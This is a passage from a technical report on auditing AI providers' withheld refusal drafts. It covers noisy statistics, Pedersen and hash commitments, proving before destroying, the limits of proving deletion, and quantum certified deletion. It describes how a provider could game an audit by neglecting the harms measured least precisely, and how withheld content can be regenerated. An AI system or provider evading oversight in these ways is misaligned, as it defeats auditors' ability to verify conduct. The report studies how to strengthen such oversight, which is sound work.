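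A provider could obscure the draft's length by sending the same notice for every refusal and padding the delay to the next multiple of ten seconds. For delays of up to a minute, measured in whole seconds, this reduces the possible values from 60 to six and the maximum leak from 5.9 bits to 2.6. It also removes most of the timing evidence that could show whether the model wrote a draft. A 30-token refusal and a 400-token draft might both be returned after ten seconds, so the auditor would have to rely on the provider's token count.

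A provider can also publish only totals and add random noise to them. If the noise comes from a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak) with a scale of 10, one refusal more or less changes the probability of any published total by at most about 10.5%, so readers learn very little about whether a particular refusal took place. The noise has a standard deviation of about 14. That hardly matters for a service with 50,000 refusals a day, but a service with 50 might publish 36 or 64. The provider should add noise only once to each total. If it published 100 versions of the same total with fresh noise each time, readers could average them and reduce the error to about 1.4.

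Noise also makes the completeness rule much less useful. If the provider adds separate noise to the numbers of attempts, generated outputs, refusals and errors, the number of attempts will typically differ from the sum of the other three by about 28, even if the provider is honest. An auditor with exact totals would notice 20 attempts without an outcome, but one with noisy totals couldn't distinguish that gap from the noise. The provider could publish noisy totals and give exact ones to an auditor bound by confidentiality, though this doesn't help outsiders.

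A provider may also change its behaviour once it knows where the auditor's information is poor. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat, 2026) models this as a game. The auditor first chooses which questions to ask and how much privacy protection to apply to each type of harm, and the developer then chooses where to focus its safety work. A developer that wants to look good has a reason to neglect the harms that the audit measures least precisely. An auditor who accepts noisy figures should therefore consider which types of refusal most need exact ones.

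The auditor's choice of records can leak information too. If an employee reports that a provider has falsified certain refusals and the auditor immediately asks for those records, the provider may be able to identify the employee. The auditor can reduce this risk by choosing records partly at random. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) studies this approach, using a limit *δ* on how much any one report may change the probabilities of the auditor's choices. It proves that such audits can outperform purely random ones by at most *δ*, so an auditor who protects the employee well in this way gains almost nothing from the report.

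## Can the withheld text be destroyed and still be covered by a proof?

Even if a provider's records reveal very little, someone could still steal or leak the withheld text. Destroying the text would end that risk, but the auditor would then need evidence that doesn't depend on it. A commitment to the text can be part of that evidence, but the type of commitment determines how long the text stays secret and how firmly the commitment ties the provider to it.

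### No commitment is safe against everyone

Suppose a model drafts a private address *m*, and the provider publishes a commitment *c* made from *m* and a random value *r*. The provider opens the commitment by revealing *m* and *r*. For a different address *m*′, there may or may not be a value *r*′ that would produce the same *c*.

If an *r*′ exists for every possible *m*′, then *c* could be a commitment to any address, so it reveals nothing about the real one. But a provider with unlimited computing power could find the matching *r*′ and claim that it had committed to *m*′ all along, so the commitment doesn't bind such a provider.

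If no *r*′ exists for any other address, the provider can't claim it committed to a different one, even with unlimited computing power. But a reader with unlimited computing power could find the address by trying every address with every random value, because only the real address would ever produce *c*.

*A Formal Analysis of the MimbleWimble Cryptocurrency Protocol* (2021) gives the same argument. According to *Inaccessible Entropy I* (2020), allowing a tiny chance of failure doesn't help. Bartusek and Khurana note in *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) that the limit also applies to commitments sent as quantum states.

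Computers and methods of attack improve, so a provider has to choose whether the commitment should keep hiding the text or keep binding the provider as they do. The text may need to stay hidden for decades, because a reader can copy a commitment today and attack it in thirty years, when a procedure for making a pathogen more transmissible may be as dangerous as ever. The commitment only needs to bind the provider until the dispute is over, since a provider that wants to change its story has to break it before then.

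### Pedersen and hash commitments

A Pedersen commitment hides the message from everyone, whatever their computing power. It uses a group of prime order *p*, which is a set of *p* numbers with a form of multiplication that never leads outside the set. Two of its members, *g* and *h*, are public. The provider turns the message into a number *m*, picks a random *r* from 0 to *p* − 1, and publishes

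*C* = *g*ᵐ × *h*ʳ

A small example uses the eleven different remainders that powers of 2 leave when divided by 23, with *g* = 2 and *h* = 3. To commit to the number 5 with *r* = 4, the provider calculates 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9, and 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12. Multiplying 9 by 12 gives 108, which leaves 16, the commitment. But 7 with *r* = 1 also gives 16, because 2⁷ = 128 leaves 13, and 13 × 3 = 39 leaves 16. Each number from 0 to 10 has exactly one *r* that leads to 16, so the commitment reveals nothing about which number the provider chose. *Speranza* (2023) compares the random factor to a one-time pad, a cipher that nobody can break without the key.

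The commitment is binding only while nobody knows the exponent *a* for which *g*ᵃ = *h*. In the example *a* is 8, because 2⁸ = 256 leaves 3. Anyone who knows *a* can calculate the *r*′ that opens the commitment to any other message. Conversely, anyone who can open a commitment in two ways can work out *a*:

*a* = (*m* − *m*′) / (*r*′ − *r*), calculated modulo *p*

Cheating is therefore at least as hard as finding *a*. *Automated Cryptographic Analysis of the Pedersen Commitment Scheme* (2017) uses this step in its formal proof of binding. In practice *p* has nearly 80 digits, and no ordinary computer could find *a* in a useful time, although a large enough quantum computer could. A provider could also cheat by choosing *a* first and calculating *h* from it, so an auditor should insist that *g* and *h* come from a public procedure that neither side controls.

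A 500-token draft has about 2,000 characters, too many to fit in a single *m*. The provider can instead hash the draft and commit to the hash. The Pedersen commitment hides the hash just as completely.

The hash commitment described earlier, SHA-256(*r* followed by *m*), guarantees neither property against an opponent with unlimited computing power. There are far more readable 500-token texts than the 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, so such a provider could find a second text with the same hash. Such a reader could also identify a message from a short list by trying every message with every *r*. With 20,000 possible addresses and a 128-bit *r*, there are about 2¹⁴² combinations. That is far fewer than the number of possible hashes, so a wrong address would almost certainly never match. Neither attack is practical on any existing computer.

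If the draft would still be dangerous in decades, the Pedersen commitment is the better choice. However, a future quantum computer could let the provider open the commitment to any text, so the auditor should disregard any opening offered after that point. A hash commitment should bind the provider to the original text for longer, because quantum computers threaten SHA-256 much less, but the secrecy of the draft then depends on nobody ever finding a serious weakness in SHA-256. That risk may be acceptable if the draft is an address that will be out of date in ten years.

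### Prove first, then destroy

A provider can keep a proof and lose the text if it works in this order:

1. Generate: the model writes the draft, using a seed that the provider can no longer change.
2. Commit: the provider registers a commitment to the draft in a transparency log.
3. Prove: the provider produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model wrote the draft and the declared filter rejected it.
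4. Publish: the auditor checks the proof and keeps a copy.
5. Destroy: the provider deletes the draft and the opening value *r*.

The provider needs the draft to calculate the proof, so it has to do this before destroying the draft. The auditor should check the proof before the provider deletes the draft, since nobody can repair a faulty proof afterwards. Anyone with a copy of the proof can recheck it at any time without the draft.

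The provider must also delete the opening value, because anyone who had it could test guesses at the draft against the commitment. The proof system needs the intermediate results of the model's calculation, but the provider has to delete those as well, because someone could work out the tokens from them.

A Pedersen commitment fits every text, so it always fits some text that the filter would reject, and a proof that such a text exists would be worthless. The provider has to prove that it knows such a text and an opening value that fits it. Since it can't find fitting opening values for two different texts without knowing *a*, this ties the proof to a single draft.

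The proof can also hide the draft less securely than the commitment does. Bartusek and Khurana note that a proof system of this general kind is unlikely to be both sound against a prover with unlimited computing power and private against a reader with unlimited computing power. If a provider chooses a Pedersen commitment for its lasting secrecy but publishes it with a proof that hides the draft only from today's computers, a future reader could attack the proof instead.

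### No way to reopen the case

Once the draft is destroyed, nobody can tell from the record whether the refusal was right. Suppose a user complains that the system refused to give the address of a public library. The proof shows that the filter rejected the draft, but neither side disputes that. The user says the draft was harmless, the provider says it contained a private address, and no judge can open the commitment to find out.

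Such disputes could be common. If a provider's filter were as imprecise as Llama Guard 3 was in the enclave experiment, around 410 of every 1,000 destroyed drafts would have been harmless. An auditor could still estimate the filter's error rate by testing it on other examples, but couldn't identify which users had been wrongly refused.

The provider could keep the drafts encrypted for a 30-day appeal period, or let an authorised reviewer read a random sample before it destroyed the rest. Both options would preserve some chance of correcting mistakes, but they wouldn't suit images that are illegal to possess. A provider may also be legally required to keep its data. The European Commission's preservation order to X, for example, would make it risky for the company to destroy blocked images without legal advice.

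### Why deletion is hard to prove

The auditor can check the first four steps of the sequence but not the last. If the provider copies a draft to a second computer and then deletes the original, the first computer will contain exactly what an honest provider's would, so no inspection of it can reveal the copy.

Encryption doesn't change this. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare an encrypted message to a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe without ever having had the key has clearly given up its contents, but someone who returns or deletes a digital message may have kept a copy, which is as good as the original if the key ever becomes available. Bartusek and Khurana conclude that cryptography can't enforce the data deletion laws of the European Union and California against a dishonest company that holds ordinary data.

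Signed statements, inspections and penalties can still make it risky to keep secret copies. Three technical methods offer stronger assurance, but each depends on assumptions that an AI provider may not meet.

### Destroying a key

A provider can encrypt each draft as soon as the model writes it and store only the encrypted version. To delete the draft, it destroys the key, which is typically 256 bits long. Every encrypted copy then becomes unreadable, including those in backups that would take days to find and erase.

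Encrypting the draft and later destroying the key is practical today, and it greatly reduces the risk that an honest provider overlooks a readable copy. But it doesn't prove deletion, because the provider could have copied the key, or the draft before encrypting it. The encrypted copies also remain, and anyone who has one could read the draft if the cipher is broken.

Protected hardware can make the claim more credible. If the model runs inside an enclave whose published program never releases the draft or the key, an attestation can show that this program ran and erased the key. The claim then depends on the enclave's security.

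### Filling the memory

If a device has only a small, fixed amount of memory, an auditor can erase the old contents by filling all of it with new data. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) presents this method for cheap devices such as sensors. The auditor sends enough random bits to fill the device's memory. The device overwrites its memory with them and then sends them back.

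A device that secretly keeps some old data has no room for all the new random bits, because random bits can't be compressed. If it keeps *k* bits, it has to guess at least *k* bits' worth of the reply, and it succeeds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. If it keeps 40 bits, or five characters of an address, its chance of success is less than one in a trillion.

The argument requires that the auditor knows the size of the memory, that nobody has altered the hardware, and that the device gets no outside help during the test. Perito and Tsudik also assume a small read-only memory that holds the code for the test.

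Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tested seven such methods on three small devices. Each run erased between 2 and 8 kilobytes (KB) and took from 1.3 seconds to almost four minutes, depending on the device and the method. A version of Perito and Tsudik's method with a shorter reply took 2.4 to 2.9 seconds for 2 KB and 23.2 seconds for 8 KB. The fastest method guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

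Three of the methods work even if the device has outside help, because they time its replies, and replies from a distant accomplice would arrive late. After 71 timed exchanges, they establish that the device has erased 90% of the memory, with a one in a thousand chance of error. None of the seven methods is designed to stop a forensic laboratory from recovering old data from the chips.

A 500-token draft takes about 2 KB, the same as the smallest amount in these tests. A provider's data centre, however, does not have a small, fixed memory. An auditor could fill an 80-gigabyte processor with random data in about a minute over a fast connection, but the provider could move the draft to any other machine in the building beforehand.

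Proofs of space show that a powerful server has set aside a certain amount of storage. According to *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), they don't work as proofs of erasure because the server needs considerably more memory than the amount it proves. A large share of its memory could therefore keep its old contents.

### Deletion with quantum states

Quantum physics offers a way around the copying problem, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can store a bit in either of two ways, called bases. Measuring the qubit in the basis used to store the bit recovers it, while measuring in the other basis gives a random result and destroys the stored bit.

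Broadbent and Islam used this in 2019 to design encryption with certified deletion. In Bartusek and Khurana's simpler version, a sender stores, for example, the bits 1, 0, 1 and 1 in four qubits, using the "message" basis for the first and third and the "check" basis for the second and fourth. The sender combines the first and third bits to disguise one secret bit, and encrypts the list of bases together with the disguised bit.

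To delete the secret, the holder measures all four qubits in the check basis and reports the results. The sender ignores the first and third results, which are random, and checks that the second is 0 and the fourth is 1. If they are, the message bits are probably gone, because the holder couldn't have known which qubits held them. A holder who cheats by measuring all four qubits in the message basis learns the message bits but has to guess the second and fourth results, and passes one time in four. With 128 check qubits, the same cheat would pass with probability 2⁻¹²⁸.

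The holder must not have the key before it reports the results. Broadbent and Islam warn that someone with both the key and the qubits could read the message without disturbing them and then produce a valid deletion certificate. *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2025) describes the same kind of cheating by a dishonest receiver in the public-key version. An AI provider could cheat even more easily, because its own model wrote the text and it could have kept a copy before the text was encrypted. Certified deletion therefore can't prove that the provider has no copy of the draft.

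Certified deletion could, however, be useful if an independent custodian stores encrypted drafts during an appeal period. The custodian could then prove at the end of the period that it had given up any chance of reading them. Certified deletion could also help with the choice between hiding and binding. Bartusek and Khurana construct a quantum commitment that binds even a provider with unlimited computing power, but at first hides the message only from readers with limited computing power. Once the recipient certifies deletion, the message stays hidden from that recipient no matter how much computing power it later acquires. This suits a single auditor better than a public log, because a log's readers couldn't copy the quantum part. After deletion, the auditor can no longer check an opening.

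Deletion can also remove evidence that an auditor needs. *How to Delete Without a Trace* (Çakan, Goyal and Raizes, 2024) presents signatures and proofs that, once deleted, leave the holder with no convincing evidence that they ever existed. Earlier deletable signatures left such evidence behind. The new schemes suit two parties who want to keep an expired contract private, but an auditor of refusals wants the evidence to remain after the content is deleted.

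Recent theoretical work has reduced the quantum resources needed for certified deletion. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier schemes meeting the standard definition without idealised assumptions needed more qubits per bit as the security level rose. At 128 qubits per bit, a 2 KB draft would need about two million qubits. The new method needs little more than one qubit per bit for long messages, or somewhat over 16,000 for the draft. In *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, Kalai and Raizes (2026) describe a scheme in which an ordinary computer can upload the data and anyone can check the deletion certificate. The server that stores the data must still be a quantum computer, and the guarantee after deletion holds only against opponents with limited computing power.

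The hardware is much further from practical use. Broadbent and Islam described their scheme as feasible with the technology of the time, since it only requires preparing and measuring single qubits. *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi, 2023) reports the first laboratory demonstration, which used single photons. The error rate was 0.96%, well below the 11% at which the basic version stops working. But the experiment had no quantum memory, so the receiver had to read or delete each photon on arrival. A later trapped-ion experiment, reported in *Device-independent quantum memory certification in two-point measurement experiments* (Santos, Tirler and colleagues, 2026), certified 35 milliseconds of storage for one qubit. That time was verified under very strict conditions, and qubits have been stored for longer, but a custodian would need to keep thousands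 of them for a 30-day appeal.

### The model can write it again

Even a provider that had erased every copy of a draft could probably recover its content. Anyone who has the model's weights, the prompt and the seed can run the model again without the filter. Rounding differences might change some words, as they do in re-execution checks, but a draft's danger seldom depends on its exact wording.

Destroying the seed doesn't prevent someone from regenerating the withheld information. If the prompt contains a directory and asks for one address from it, almost any seed will produce the same address. At temperature zero, the model doesn't need a seed. For less predictable content, if one fresh draft in *N* contains the same information, someone would need about *N* runs on average to get it. In Larsen's experiment, a model gave the full copyrighted passage in 3 of 20 attempts, or about once every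 seven runs. Even if only one draft in 10,000 contained a working procedure, a machine that took ten seconds per draft would need about 28 hours on average to produce one, though someone would still have to recognise it.

The provider could destroy the prompt as well, but the user may remember it, and a log with an unsalted hash of the prompt lets others test guesses about it. A similar prompt may also yield equivalent content. The provider can't reasonably destroy the weights, because it needs them to serve its other customers.

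If a provider destroys a blocked picture of a real person and the seed that produced it, it may be unable to recreate that exact picture, but it could still generate another picture of the same person that would be just as harmful.

### Unrecoverable by whom?

A claim that a withheld text is unrecoverable must therefore specify who cannot recover it, what resources they have and what counts as recovery. A precise claim might be that the auditor, with today's computers and everything it holds, has less than one chance in a trillion of producing the draft or an equivalent. The public, the auditor and the provider start with different information, so each must lack different things for the text to be unrecoverable to them.

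| Party | What it must not hold | How it might still get the content |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The draft; the opening value; a guessable hash of the draft; the prompt, if the model's weights are public | Getting a similar prompt past the filter, or using another model |
| Auditor | The same items; the decryption key; samples of the draft's tokens or embeddings; the prompt together with unfiltered access to the model | Running the prompt on another model, if the auditor knows it from a test request |
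| Provider | The draft and all its copies; the opening value; the decryption key; intermediate results; the seed and the prompt, since it keeps the weights | Running its own model, without the filter, on a similar prompt |

A provider can meet the conditions for the public with existing tools if its weights are secret and its records don't reveal too much. It can meet most of the conditions for the auditor by sending only a commitment, a proof and a verdict. The conditions for the provider itself depend on deletions that nobody can verify. Even if those conditions were met, at best the exact text would be unrecoverable, and the provider could still generate similar content.

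The parties could also recover the text by combining what they kept. If an auditor kept an encrypted draft and an employee of the provider kept the key, they could decrypt the draft together. The auditor should therefore delete its encrypted copies too, even though it can't read them without the key.
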